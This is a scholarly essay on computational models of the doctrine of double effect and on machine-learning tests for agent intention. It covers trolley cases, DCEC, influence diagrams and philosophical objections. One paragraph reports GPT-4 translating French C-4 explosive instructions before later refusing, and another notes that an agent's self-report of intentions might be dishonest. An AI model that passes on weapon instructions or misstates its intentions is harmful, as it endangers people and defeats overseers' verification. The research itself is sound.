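Under the definition, a harm is a means to a good effect if the good effect holds later than the harm and would not occur if we deleted the objects involved in the harm. For example, someone throws a stone at a window. If we delete the stone, the window stays whole, so the throw was a means to breaking it.

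This formula also corrects the printed one, which has $\Gamma-\otimes(\Gamma,\odot(f))$ on the left. Since $\otimes$ denotes what remains after the deletion, subtracting it from $\Gamma$ leaves only the formulae that mention the victim. The text describes the opposite operation, which removes those formulae and keeps the rest. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord print the same doubled $\Gamma$ in the conference proceedings, so the mistake seems to have carried over into the published version.

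In the third step, removing premises can let us prove something new, which is normally impossible in logic. This is possible here because fluents in the event calculus persist by default. If we delete the event that stops a trolley, the trolley keeps going, and we can prove that it reaches people it would otherwise have missed.

The deletion works on names, so it could miss a formula that refers to the victim by another description. The simple version prevents this by assuming that every object has at most one name or expression referring to it. Under that assumption, Moe could not also be *owner(knife)*, and the knife story could not arise. A second version therefore drops the assumption and also deletes any formula containing a term that $\Gamma$ proves equal to one of the victim's names.

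This deletion is coarser than the interventions that Pereira and Saptawijaya borrow from Pearl. It removes the man and everything that anybody does to him, whereas an intervention makes his death false but leaves him in place. The deletion can therefore make a mere side effect look like a means.

### From a duty to an intention

The two test cases put two people in danger instead of five. $P_1$ and $P_2$ stand at positions 4 and 5 on the main track, and the trolley advances one position at each moment. In the first case, the agent can switch the trolley at position 3 to a side track, where $P_3$ is standing. In the second, the agent can push $P_3$ onto position 3 of the main track, which stops the trolley and kills him.

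The modeller does not write down what the agent intends. Instead, $\Gamma$ contains a duty to save the pair, which we can abbreviate as $\chi$:

$$\chi=\neg\exists y\,Holds(dead(P_1),y)\;\land\;\neg\exists y\,Holds(dead(P_2),y)$$

The intention then follows in a few steps.

1. The agent knows that it is in the trolley situation, so it believes this too.
2. The agent believes that in this situation it ought to bring about $\chi$.
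3. It really ought to: $\mathbf{O}(a,now,\sigma,\chi)$.
4. A rule of DCEC says that an agent in this position knows that it intends to do its duty: $\mathbf{K}(a,now,\mathbf{I}(a,now,\chi))$.
5. Whatever an agent knows is true, so $\mathbf{I}(a,now,\chi)$.

(The printed grammar of DCEC allows only duties to perform or refrain from an action. A duty to bring about $\chi$ would need a slightly more generous grammar.)

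Govindarajulu and Bringsjord would prefer the agent to work out its duty from more basic premises. They defend the shortcut by saying that experimenters also tell their human subjects to save the people on the track. The approach improves on HERA's list by making the intention depend on the agent's beliefs, so an agent that did not realise where it was would not acquire the intention. But the modeller still decides what the agent aims to do, by writing the duty instead of the intention.

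### What the simulations tested

Each death has utility −1, everything else has utility 0, and the threshold $\gamma$ is 0.5. The results were:

| | Throwing the switch | Pushing the man |
|---|---|---|
| Formulae in $\Gamma$ | 39 | 38 |
| Simulating the case without the action | 0.591 s | 0.602 s |
| Simulating it with the action | 1.116 s | 0.801 s |
| F4 | Holds (0.49 s) | Fails (0.055 s) |
| Verdict | Permissible | Impermissible |

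Checking F1, F3a and F3b took another 0.57 seconds for both cases together, and all three held in both.

We can see how F4 separates the cases by deleting every formula that mentions $P_3$. In the first case, this removes the information that someone is on the side track. The instruction to switch the trolley mentions only the trolley and the tracks, so it stays. The trolley still turns and $P_1$ and $P_2$ still live, so the death was a side effect. In the second case, the instruction to push mentions $P_3$, so it is deleted too. Nothing then stops the trolley, which reaches $P_1$ at time 4, so the death was a means.

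These results do little to support the argument for intensional operators. The two cases differ only in F4, which contains no operator for knowledge, belief or intention. Both actions pass F3b, so on this analysis an agent that shoves a man under a trolley does not intend him any harm. The logic has no rule for inferring that an agent intends what it uses as a means. This fits Mangan's reading, in which the second condition concerns only the ultimate end, but it also means that the mental part of the logic does not affect the verdict in either trolley case.

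The operators would be useful in the case of the pilot who hates the factory's neighbours. If $\Gamma$ includes the statement that he intends their deaths, his raid fails F3b, just as it fails HERA's second condition.

F4 also has the same trouble with the heart transplant case as the 2015 program and HERA, because it applies to every good effect, intended or not. DCEC already has an operator that could pick out the intended good effects, but F4 does not use it.

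### Does this version include triple effect?

In Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's description, triple effect permits an action in which a harm serves as a means, provided the agent does not explicitly intend the harm. They claim that their version of double effect subsumes triple effect through its fourth condition. They did not simulate Loop Track, where the two doctrines give different verdicts, but we can apply their conditions to it.

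Turning the trolley is not forbidden in itself, and Ned's duty is to save the five, so he intends nothing bad. To check F4, we delete every formula that mentions the man on the loop. The trolley still turns, but nothing slows it, and it kills the five. The man's death is therefore a means of saving them, so F4 forbids turning the trolley, although the doctrine of triple effect permits it.

"Subsumes" may mean only that the conditions contain those of triple effect and add F4, in which case dropping F4 should give triple effect. Without F4, Ned may turn the trolley, as Kamm's doctrine allows. But pushing the man in front of the trolley also becomes permissible, because it failed only F4, and Kamm's doctrine forbids it. Neither keeping nor dropping F4 gives her verdicts on both cases. To get them, the logic would need a rule that an agent who pushes a man into a trolley's path intends the trolley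 to hit him, while an agent who turns a trolley towards him does not.

(The paper's conclusion also claims the first computational simulations of the doctrine. Pereira and Saptawijaya had run programs for both double and triple effect by 2009.)

### An agent that would rather be elsewhere

The informal version of the doctrine in the 2017 paper has a fifth clause, absent from all the earlier programs: if the action has bad effects, the agent would rather the situation were different, so that it did not have to act. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord took the idea from the philosopher Haig Khatchadourian and did not formalize it at first, because it requires reasoning about what the agent would do in hypothetical circumstances.

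Later that year, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *Counterfactual Conditionals in Quantified Modal Logic*, split the clause into two conditions. The agent must want to be in a different situation where at least one permitted action has no bad effects. It must also believe that it would not perform the harmful action in such a situation.

The second half needs a rule for counterfactuals. In this formalization, "if $\varphi$ were true, $\psi$ would be" follows from $\Gamma$ if some part of $\Gamma$ is consistent with $\varphi$ and, together with $\varphi$, proves $\psi$. It also follows if $\varphi$ contradicts itself. For a counterfactual that an agent believes, the program uses only that agent's beliefs.

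The rule is very permissive because it lets us choose which part of $\Gamma$ to keep. Suppose Hank did not throw the switch, the five died, and they do not die if he throws it. We can prove that they would have lived had he thrown it if we keep the last statement, or that they would still have died if we keep only the fact that they died. In the same way, an agent that believes it is about to perform the harmful action could satisfy both the fifth clause and its opposite.

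ShadowProver derived the first half of the clause in 0.78 seconds and the second in about 8.4. It searches through subsets of the premises, and there can be exponentially many of these. On 16 small test problems with 2 to 15 premises, proving a true counterfactual took 2.5 seconds on average and up to 11.

The premises of the derivation include common knowledge that agents should do only what is not forbidden, and that outside a dilemma they will choose an action with only good effects. So the reluctance comes from an assumption about agents in general. A modeller would have to change that assumption to represent someone who relishes the dilemma.

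The 2017 paper glosses the fifth clause as "the action is unavoidable", but the clause's two formal halves do not require this. They concern what the agent wants and what it would do in other situations, and neither covers the other options it has now. A reluctant agent could therefore satisfy both and still have overlooked a harmless alternative. A program that applied them would still lack the duty, stated in the *New Catholic Encyclopedia*, to get the good effect without the bad one where possible.

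### Checking somebody else's agent

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord propose two uses for their conditions. A programmer can build an agent that reasons in DCEC from the start, or can add a layer that checks an existing system's decisions, much as software verifiers check programs. They say the existing system could be a planner, a neural network or anything else, provided that it exposes its intentions at any given time and the actions its rules prohibit.

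An agent's utility function is not enough to determine whether it complies with the doctrine of double effect. Two driving systems with the same utilities could both hit a dog to avoid a person, yet one could violate the doctrine because it has the goal of killing dogs. We also can't always calculate intentions from utilities. Most people would love to win a million dollars but don't intend to, because they know it is out of their reach.

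A system that reveals only its inputs and outputs is therefore impossible to verify. The verifier could ask it to state its intentions, but would then have to trust that the answer was honest. A system at the other extreme leaves all its beliefs and intentions open to inspection. The "gray box" requirement gets its name because it falls between these extremes. Meeting it would be most of the work of verifying a neural network trained without explicit goals.

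An ordinary planner easily meets half of the requirement, since its goal is explicit. For the means test, they sketch a rule based on the order of actions. An effect is a means to a second effect if it is a precondition of one action and a later action adds the second effect. This rule gives wrong answers for the robot that serves tea to Bob and then to Alice. Bob's wanting tea is a precondition of serving him, and serving Alice comes later, so the rule makes Bob's wanting tea a means to Alice's having tea. The rule does not make it a means to Bob's having tea, because the same action requires it and provides his tea. The deletion test of Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel gives the right answer in both cases.

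"On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect" also considers agents that maximise a reward under uncertainty. Such models often treat each state of the world as a single unit, so a verifier would have to break states into good and bad features, then specify which states the agent is aiming for. The paper describes both sketches as preliminary, and its 2017 conditions cannot represent how likely an effect is.

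### Self-sacrifice and armed attackers

By 2019 the same researchers had found that standard double effect fails to match human judgement when the agent can sacrifice itself, and they extended their formalism to cover such cases. Suppose Ian is heavy enough to stop the trolley himself, and he jumps onto the track instead of shoving the heavy man. His death has utility −1, like anyone else's, and it is the means of saving the people on the track. F4 forbids the jump for the same reason it forbids the shove, though many people would call the jump heroic.

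A modeller could exempt from F3b and F4 any harm that agents accept for themselves. The fluent $dead(P)$ already shows who dies, so the program needs no further information. But the exemption would be a moral decision about whose harm counts, and the modeller could not derive it from the logic of means and ends.

In 2021 the group proposed using its ethical reasoning software to stop mass shootings. In one simulation the software locks the attacker's gun, and in another it allows the police to neutralise him. If the police kill him and his death saves his victims, the 2017 version of F4 would classify the death as a means. On Mangan's reading, Aquinas held that public officers may intend such a killing for the common good, but the 2017 conditions contain no such exception.

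## Inferring intention from how an agent chooses

HERA takes an agent's intentions from a list, and DCEC derives them from a duty that the modeller writes down. Other researchers compute intentions from the agent's beliefs, its preferences and the options it had. They reason that intentions explain choices, so an agent did not intend an effect if it would have acted the same way even if its action had made no difference to that effect.

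### Bratman's marks of intention

The philosophical basis comes from Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), whose tests for intention Kamm borrowed to defend triple effect. Bratman argued that a person who intends a means plans how to bring it about, rejects conflicting plans and keeps track of whether she is succeeding. Someone who only foresees a side effect need not do any of this.

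The terror bomber has to find out when most civilians will be at home and which bombs will kill them, whereas the strategic bomber can do his job without knowing either. Bratman imagines each of them considering a troop movement that would be useful but would alarm the enemy into evacuating the civilians. The terror bomber has to reject the movement because it would ruin his plan, but it doesn't conflict with anything the strategic bomber intends. After the raid, the terror bomber needs to know how many people died and has a reason to go back if too few did, while the strategic bomber only needs to know whether the factory is still standing.

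The two pilots may behave identically on the day of the raid. The marks of intention mostly concern what each pilot would do if the facts were different, so a program can use these marks only if it has a model of how the agent chooses.

### Decision diagrams and human judgements

Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2015), in *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*, use an *influence diagram* to infer intention. Like a set of structural equations, it has a node for each feature of the situation, but it also has nodes for the agent's decisions and for what the agent values. A *policy* assigns a choice to every decision node. They assume the agent follows the policy with the highest expected utility, written $\sigma^*$, and their program finds the best outcome the agent can foresee under it.

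To separate what the agent intends from what it merely foresees, the program removes nodes and solves the diagram again. A set of nodes $I$, with their foreseen values, is an intention if

$$\sigma^*_{\setminus I}\neq\sigma^*$$

and no smaller set has the same effect. Here $\sigma^*_{\setminus I}$ is the best policy once $I$ is gone. In Bystander, if we remove the five people, the agent no longer has a reason to throw the switch, so the agent intends to save them. If we remove the man on the side track, the agent still throws it, so the agent does not intend his death. In Loop Track, removing the collision changes the policy but removing the death doesn't. The agent therefore intends to hit the man but not to kill him.

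An intention can also include later actions. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues describe a track where one person is on the main line, five are on a side track, and a second switch leads from the side track to an empty one. Throwing the first switch looks terrible on its own because it sends the trolley towards the five, but the agent plans to throw the second as well. The program solves for both decisions together, so it includes the second switch in the intention and counts everyone as saved.

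An observer usually doesn't know what the agent values. The program therefore starts with probabilities for different desires, including a 10% chance that the agent wants as many deaths as possible, and updates them with Bayes' rule after seeing what the agent does. This gives $p$, the probability that the agent intended to harm someone. If $n$ is the number of lives saved minus the number lost, the program's estimate of how likely people are to call the action permissible is

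$$0.8\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{-7(0.3-p)}}+0.2\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.3n}}.$$

Suppose throwing the switch saves five people and kills one, so $n=4$. The estimate is 0.80 if the observer thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent meant harm, and it falls to 0.31 if the observer thinks the chance is 50%. When $p=1$, the estimate can't exceed 0.21 however many people the action saves, so the formula is a softened version of the ban on intended harm.

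Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues compared the program's output with the answers of 100 people recruited online. The participants read 11 versions of Bystander in which Hank throws the switch, with one, two or five strangers or Hank's brother on each track. They said whether throwing the switch was permissible, whether Hank did it to kill those on the side track, and whether he did it to spare those on the main track. They also rated whether Hank believed that all lives should count equally or only those of loved ones.

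Participants found the action more permissible the more lives it saved on balance, and less permissible if the victim was Hank's brother. They were most inclined to think Hank meant to kill when he saved no more people than he killed or when he turned the trolley towards his brother. The program's predictions correlated with participants' answers at $R=0.97$. For a simpler version with three adjustable parameters instead of five, the correlation was 0.95.

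The fit is close, but it is not evidence about means, because all 11 versions have an ordinary side track, where nobody's death helps to save anyone. A participant who thought that Hank meant to kill must have thought that he wanted the victim dead as an end. For Loop Track, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues rely on an earlier finding that people judge throwing the switch less permissible there than in Bystander. Their analysis explains the direction of that difference, but they did not test its size, and they do not report trying the fitted program on new arrangements.

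### Would the agent still act if the outcome were certain?

Another way to test for intention is to leave an outcome in the story but make it certain. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, do this with structural equations, to which they add the agent's probabilities and utilities. Let $EU(a)$ be the expected utility of action $a$. Let $EU(a'\mid O'\leftarrow a)$ be the expected utility of doing $a'$ instead, while the variables in the set $O'$ keep the values that $a$ would have given them. The agent intends to affect the variables in $O$ by doing $a$ if and only if some set $O'$ that contains $O$ satisfies

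$$EU(a)\le\max_{a'\in REF(a)}EU(a'\mid O'\leftarrow a)$$

and no smaller part of $O'$ does. $REF(a)$, the *reference set*, contains the alternatives with which we compare $a$. In words, $O'$ is the smallest set of results that would remove the agent's reason for doing $a$ if the agent could have them anyway.

We can try both tests on Hank in Bystander and Ned in Loop Track. Each death counts as −1 in the agent's utility, and the effort of throwing the switch counts as −0.1. In both cases, throwing the switch has a total utility of −1.1 and doing nothing has a utility of −5.

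| Case | Outcome | Utility of doing nothing if the outcome is certain | Utility of throwing / doing nothing if we remove the feature | Does the agent intend it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bystander | The five survive | 0 | −1.1 / 0 (no five) | Yes |
| Bystander | The trolley hits the man | −6 | −0.1 / −5 (no collision) | No |
| Bystander | The man dies | −6 | −0.1 / −5 (no death) | No |
| Loop Track | The five survive | 0 | −1.1 / 0 (no five) | Yes |
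| Loop Track | The trolley hits the man | −1 | −5.1 / −5 (no collision) | Yes |
| Loop Track | The man dies | −6 | −0.1 / −5 (no death) | No |

In the third column, the agent intends the outcome if doing nothing is worth at least −1.1, the value of throwing the switch in the original story. If the trolley were certain to hit the man on the loop whatever Ned did, it would also be certain to stop, so Ned would not need to throw the switch. In the fourth column, the agent intends the outcome if doing nothing becomes the better choice, and the two tests agree on every line.

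DCEC lacked a rule that an agent intends any harm it uses as a means, but neither test needs a separate rule for this. The calculation used for Loop Track also shows that Ian intends the collision in the footbridge case.

The definition refers to sets because an agent can have several reasons for acting. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine that Louis plants a bomb because he wants both Rufus and Sibella dead. If Rufus were certain to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and if Sibella were certain to die, he would still plant it to kill Rufus. He loses his motive only when both deaths are certain, so he intends both. If he wants only Rufus dead, making that death certain is enough to remove his motive, so the set contains only Rufus's death, and Sibella's is a side effect.

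An agent can intend to affect something without intending the particular result that follows. A surgeon who performs a dangerous cancer operation intends to affect whether the patient lives, but does not intend the patient's death if it occurs. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore add that the intended result is the one with the highest expected utility of those the agent thinks possible.

### Outcomes that happen by luck

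Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, show that this last step can go wrong. In their example, a recommender system chooses videos and earns a reward when the user watches. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which earns the system an even larger reward, but the system cannot cause this. Under the 2018 definition, the system intends only this kind of watching, because it is the best possible result. When the system shows addictive videos and the user watches because of them, the definition does not count that watching as intended.

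Ward and colleagues instead let the intended results depend on how chance factors turn out. They call each way these could turn out a *setting*. An agent that follows policy $\pi$ intentionally causes the outcome of $O$ in setting $e$ if there is a set of variables $Y$ containing $O$, and sets of settings $W$ with $e$ among those for $O$, such that for some alternative policy $\hat\pi$

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U]\le\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\big[U_{Y_\pi|W}\big].$$

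Neither $Y$ nor any of the sets of settings can be made smaller. On the right-hand side, the agent follows $\hat\pi$, but in the settings in $W$ the variables in $Y$ take the values they would have had under $\pi$. Trolley cases are deterministic, so the two definitions give the results in the table.

Ward and colleagues prove that an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if its decision causes that outcome in the agent's own model of the world. The recommender therefore can't intend the user to fall asleep. The outcome must also lie on a path from the decision to something the agent values, as we would expect of an end or a means.

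Using the agent's own model helps with the case of the pilot who bombs a factory without knowing that it is empty. HERA forbids the raid because the civilians' deaths actually bring about the surrender. But the pilot believes that destroying the factory will bring it about. He would still have a reason to bomb the factory if the civilians were certain to die whether or not he flew, so he does not intend their deaths.

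### Testing agents that have learned their behaviour

An agent trained by machine learning doesn't come with a readable list of beliefs and utilities. Ward and colleagues therefore give a second definition that uses behaviour alone. We change the environment so that the outcome is certain, and see whether the agent's policy changes:

$$\Gamma(\mathcal M)\neq\Gamma(\mathcal M_{Y_\pi|W}).$$

Here $\Gamma$ gives the policy the agent adopts in each environment, $\mathcal M$ is the original environment, and $Y$ and $W$ must again be as small as possible. Ward and colleagues prove that this definition agrees with their first if the agent behaves optimally in every altered environment and departs from the alternative policy only when doing so gives strictly higher utility.

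They apply the test to experiments that other researchers ran with CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs past obstacles to collect a coin. One agent had trained only on levels with the coin at the far right-hand end. When the experimenters put the coin directly in front of it, it carried on to the end as before, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, collected the coin and stopped heading for the end. By the behavioural test, that agent had intended to get the coin. (Ward and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check every smaller set of outcomes, which would be infeasible.)

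Ward and colleagues also tested GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023, by changing the text it was given. They told it to make a user say "banana", and it dropped hints about yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user mentioned a banana first, but not if the user mentioned an apple. When they added that the user would say "banana" only after "monkey", GPT-4 aimed for "monkey" first, as an agent that intends a means should, and its printed reasoning named this as a necessary step. That reasoning adds to the evidence only if it reflects what produced the messages, which this test can't establish.

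The test failed on a more serious example. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4. Ward and colleagues then added a sentence in which the user claimed to already know how to make C-4, and GPT-4 refused. Its behaviour changed once the user's knowledge was certain, so by the definition it had originally intended to give the user that knowledge. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised the instructions until the new sentence named the explosive, or that the sentence shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm. Either way, the sentence changed more than the user's knowledge. Changing only one variable is much harder with a sentence than with an intervention on an equation.

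Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, develops another test for use after an accident. It uses *probabilistic model checking*, which calculates exactly how likely an agent is to reach a given kind of state, such as a collision. The method first appeared in a 2023 conference paper. Let $P$ be the probability that the agent reaches the state under its own policy, and let $P_{\min}$ and $P_{\max}$ be the lowest and highest probabilities that any comparable policy could achieve. Cano Córdoba defines

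$$\text{agency}=P_{\max}-P_{\min},\qquad\text{intention quotient}=\frac{P-P_{\min}}{P_{\max}-P_{\min}}.$$

Suppose a car approaching a pedestrian could make the probability of a collision as low as 0.1 or as high as 0.7, and its actual policy makes it 0.6. Its agency is 0.6 and its intention quotient is about 0.83. In his case study, Cano Córdoba counts average agency of at least 0.5 with a quotient of at least 0.75 as evidence of intentional behaviour, and the same agency with a quotient of at most 0.25 as evidence against it. He averages over the moments before the accident, giving more weight to those when the car had more influence. If the result is inconclusive, the program examines similar sequences of events with changes such as a drier road. The model of the street has about 120,000 states, and each calculation generally takes less than a second.

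A high quotient shows that the agent did nearly everything it could to make the harm likely, but it doesn't show why the agent did so. If the strategic bomber's raid is certain to kill civilians and he could have stayed home, his agency and his quotient are both 1, the same as the terror bomber's. If we compare only policies that complete each pilot's mission, all of them kill the civilians, so agency is zero and the test is inconclusive for both pilots.

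Bratman's marks suggest moving the civilians to another town and seeing which pilot follows them. But Cano Córdoba's automatic methods for generating similar sequences keep only those that still end in the harm, so they would leave out one in which the pilot flies to the factory and kills nobody. He also allows a human expert to propose sequences, and the expert would have to add this one.

Watching an agent for longer doesn't necessarily help either. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies agents that correctly predict the effects of their own actions in the environment where we observe them. It shows that two such agents can match all our observations but have different internal models and choose differently when something else in the environment changes.

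Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical system that chooses between treatments 0 and 1 for a disease that blood pressure also affects. Suppose a second drug fixes every patient's blood pressure at a particular level. Under one internal model, treatment 0 would succeed for 20% of patients and treatment 1 for 80%. Under another, the figures are 80% and 40%. Both models fit the same earlier data perfectly, so we can't determine from those data which treatment the system would choose. In some other cases, they can at least rule out certain choices.

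This matters for any definition based on what an agent would do if an outcome were certain. Past behaviour may not show what the agent would do, so an observer generally has to make the outcome certain and watch. Bellot and colleagues also prove that an observer can't determine from behaviour alone how harmful an agent believes its decisions are. These beliefs matter to double effect because its proportionality condition weighs the good effect against the harm the agent foresees.

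### What the modeller still chooses

These methods replace a list of intentions with other inputs, and the verdict can be just as sensitive to those inputs. The most familiar problem is the choice of variables. In the table, Ned intends the collision but not the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner point out that he intends the death if a single variable represents both. They think this is the better model of someone who can't imagine hitting the man without killing him.

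A less obvious difficulty arises when an agent values two things and one causes the other. In one example, a student wants good grades for their own sake and also wants the job they lead to. If the grades were certain, the job would be too, and she would have no reason to study. The set containing only the grades is therefore enough, so under the definition she does not intend to get the job.

The same structure can hide malice. Suppose the pilot of a strategic bomber wants to destroy a factory and also hates the people living nearby, who will die when it explodes. If the factory's destruction were certain, their deaths would be too, so the definition counts the deaths as unintended. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner solve the student's case by adding a variable for her sense of accomplishment, which separates what she values about the grades from the grades themselves. If we add a similar variable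 for the enemy's lost production, the definition counts the deaths as intended, but we had to know about the pilot's grudge to see that the model needed this variable.

The inferred intention also depends on the reference set. Suppose someone can save George, save both Tom and Jim but ruin his new shoes, or do nothing. He values each life at 10 and the shoes at 10.5, and the trouble of any rescue counts as 1 against it. Saving George is worth 9, saving the other two 8.5, and doing nothing 0, so he saves George. If the reference set contains only doing nothing, he intends just to save George. If it also includes saving Tom and Jim, he intends to protect his shoes as well. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner prefer the second answer and suggest including options that society regards as moral, which brings a moral judgement into the definition of intention.

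We can't avoid choosing which alternatives to compare by always including every option. Suppose that a philanthropist can pay for five schools and four clinics, or for two schools and five clinics. He values each building at 1, and either programme costs him 1 to run. He chooses the first programme, which is worth 8. If the five schools were going to be built whatever he did, he would switch to the second, which would then be worth 9, so the definition implies that he intended only the schools. If we compare his choice only with doing nothing, the definition implies that he intended both the schools and the clinics.

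Utilities can also determine the verdict, as the heart transplant case shows. Some earlier formalisms forbid Hank from throwing the switch because the man's death happens to save a patient. But with the numbers in our table, Hank does not intend the death. If the five were certain to live, only the patient would die if Hank did nothing, giving a utility of −1, which is slightly better than the −1.1 for throwing the switch.

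But if the man's organs would save two patients, doing nothing would be worth −2 even with the five safe. Hank would still throw the switch, this time for the organs, so he now intends the death. That fairly describes an agent who considers only the number of deaths. Most bystanders, though, would presumably refuse to kill a man for his organs. We can represent this by making a death that Hank causes worth −3 instead of −1. Throwing the switch is then worth −3.1, so he would leave it alone if the five were safe, and the death becomes a side effect again.

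Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that agents don't have complete probabilities and utilities, and that maximising expected utility may not be the right rule for making decisions. They suggest trying their definitions with sets of probabilities, or with other rules such as maximin, which ranks options by their worst outcomes.

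## The case that intention does not decide permissibility

Programs that test an agent's intentions rest on the assumption that intentions help determine what the agent may do. Many philosophers now reject this assumption. McMahan (2009) defends it in *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War*, but he thinks that criticism in recent decades has probably made double effect a minority view among moral philosophers. The critics agree that intentions matter when we judge a person, but they deny that a bad intention can make an otherwise permissible action impermissible.

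### The pilot who asks for advice

Thomson (1991), in *Self-Defense*, imagines a pilot with orders to bomb a town that contains a munitions factory and a children's hospital. He asks us whether he may drop the bombs. If intention decides permissibility, we have to reply that he may if he would be aiming at the factory, but not if he would be aiming at the children, though the same children will die in either case. Thomson finds it absurd to answer a question about the raid by telling the pilot to examine his own intentions.

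Her second example is Alfred, who wants his dying wife to die sooner. He buys what he takes to be poison and plans to give it to her, not knowing that it is the only cure for her illness. Thomson thinks it is obviously permissible for him to give it to her, since she needs it to live. He would be gravely at fault for doing so, but in her view fault is separate from permissibility, and a person can also do something wrong without being to blame.

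In a footnote, Thomson says that a version of the doctrine that tests only the order of causes "has no future at all". A programmer might adopt this version to avoid the objection, since it leaves intentions out. Suppose that a raid destroys both the factory and the hospital, and the enemy surrenders because the children were killed and not because the munitions were lost. Thomson thinks the reason for the surrender can hardly show that the pilot was wrong to drop his bombs. Her case resembles the raid on the empty factory, which HERA and the 2015 program of Berreby and colleagues both forbid.

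### Two uses of a principle

If Thomson is right, we still have to explain why intention seems to matter so much in some cases. In his part of Scanlon and Dancy's *Intention and Permissibility*, T. M. Scanlon suggests that people confuse two uses of a moral principle. An agent can use it while deliberating, to identify the considerations for or against an action. A critic can use it afterwards, to assess how the agent weighed them. If you break a promise for money, a critic can truly say that you treated your own profit as a good enough reason. But when you were deciding, the fact that you had made the promise was what counted against breaking it.

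Scanlon applies this to two hospital cases. In the first, five patients need a drug, and a sixth would need the whole supply. The staff may give it to the five. In the second, the sixth patient still needs the drug but the five need organs, and the staff may not let him die in order to use his. The staff withhold the same drug from the same man in both cases, and Scanlon explains the difference by their duty to treat him rather than by their intention. That duty has an exception for others who need the drug, but none for people who would benefit from his death. Staff who withhold the drug for his organs do intend his death, but their action is wrong because nothing justified withholding it.

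He tentatively generalises this into a constraint: apart from cases such as self-defence, the advantages that other people would gain from someone's death or injury cannot justify killing or injuring that person. We could program this without any list of intentions. The program would delete every benefit that depends on the harm and weigh whatever is left. On the footbridge, this deletes every benefit, so Ian may not push. In the heart transplant case, the patient's recovery no longer counts but the survival of the five does, so Hank may throw the switch. The 2015 program, HERA and DCEC all forbid him to do so.

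The rule forbids turning the trolley in Loop Track, because the five survive only if it hits the man. Yet turning it seems permissible to Scanlon, and he cites the case as a difficulty for his constraint. He also concedes that he has no general proof that intention never decides permissibility.

### Other explanations of the same cases

Foot had already argued in 1967 that the distinction between the duty not to injure and the duty to give aid better explains the cases of the judge and the tram driver. In another of her cases, a hospital could save five patients by making a gas, but this would release lethal fumes into the room of another patient, who cannot be moved. His death would be a side effect, since it would be of no use to anyone, yet Foot thinks the hospital may not make the gas. She holds that the duty not to injure is stricter, and the hospital would be injuring one person to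 aid five, whereas the driver must choose between injuring one and injuring five.

This case is awkward for the formal work. Let $S=1$ mean that the hospital makes the gas and $H=1$ that the fumes reach the sixth patient, and the equations are exactly those of Bystander. A program that permits Hank to throw the switch will therefore permit the hospital to make the gas, unless someone adds information about who is injuring and who is aiding. (Foot later changed her mind about part of this. In 1985 she wrote that she had been wrong to think the distinction between direct and indirect intention irrelevant to moral judgement.)

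Alison McIntyre, who sets out the criticisms in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, doubts that a single doctrine underlies the traditional examples. Whether a raid on a factory is permissible depends partly on whether the attackers warned the civilians and took precautions to spare them, as international humanitarian law requires. Whether a doctor may give a dying patient a risky dose of a painkiller depends partly on the patient's consent. The four conditions mention neither warnings nor consent. Critics argue that such requirements, once spelled out, fully explain why the harm is justified. The examples may then have nothing in common except that each is an exception to the general ban on killing.

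She also suggests why they came to look like one doctrine. Catholic moralists who started from an absolute ban on causing death would have had to forbid self-defence and dangerous surgery. Restricting the ban to *intentional* killing let them allow all their exceptions at once.

### Two cars and a dog

A programmer has to take sides over Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's two driving systems, which have the same utilities and both hit a dog because they would otherwise hit a person. The second car has learned to like killing dogs and intends to kill them whenever it can. It therefore violates F3b, the ban on intending a bad effect, and only the first car acts permissibly. (The two cars can share a utility function because it measures how good an outcome is, not what the car likes.)

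If the second car had hit the person instead, it would have failed F2, assuming that a person's death is worse than a dog's. Both of its options are therefore forbidden, so a car that performs only permitted actions could take neither. The person in the road is in the same position as Alfred's wife, whose life depends on somebody with a bad intention.

A sceptic would conclude that both cars may hit the dog, and must. The second car needs retraining, because on another day it will swerve towards a dog that it could have missed. The sceptic has the stronger position on what the car should do at that moment, since no one gains if it hits the person instead. However, this does not discredit the whole doctrine, because the dog's death is not a means to sparing the person, who would be just as safe if the dog jumped clear. We could therefore drop F3b and keep F4, the ban on using harm as a means.

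### What defenders reply

A defender can say that the second car had another option, hitting the dog in order to spare the person. McMahan first answers the case of Alfred in this way, arguing that what an agent may do depends on the available options, not on which of them the agent is willing to take. He adds that Alfred's false belief complicates the case, because "permissible" can mean permissible given the facts or given what the agent believes. To represent the defender's reply, a program would have to choose among action-intention pairs, but Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's conditions take the intention as given and test only the action.

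In later work, Scanlon objected that people can choose their actions but not what to see as a reason. McMahan replies with the case of someone who could easily save a stranger but cares nothing for her and would gain nothing by saving her. His only reason to save her is her need. If he cannot choose to see that as a reason, he cannot choose to save her, and on Scanlon's view it would not be wrong to let her die. This is a good reply about people, who can reconsider what their reasons are, but it is less convincing about a car that has learned a fixed preference for killing dogs and may be unable to reconsider it.

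McMahan also thinks that Thomson misdescribes the advice a defender would give. People who are trying to act permissibly usually have no settled intention until they know what is permissible, so they would find none by looking inward. A terror bomber who asks already has a purpose and wants to know whether he may drop his bombs for it, and the answer is no. Holton adds that people under temptation often need to examine their motives to find out whether they are keeping to their earlier resolutions. He grants that this weakens the argument against the doctrine but does not restore the doctrine. Both replies show that the advice need not be absurd, but neither explains why the pilot's purpose should affect what he may do.

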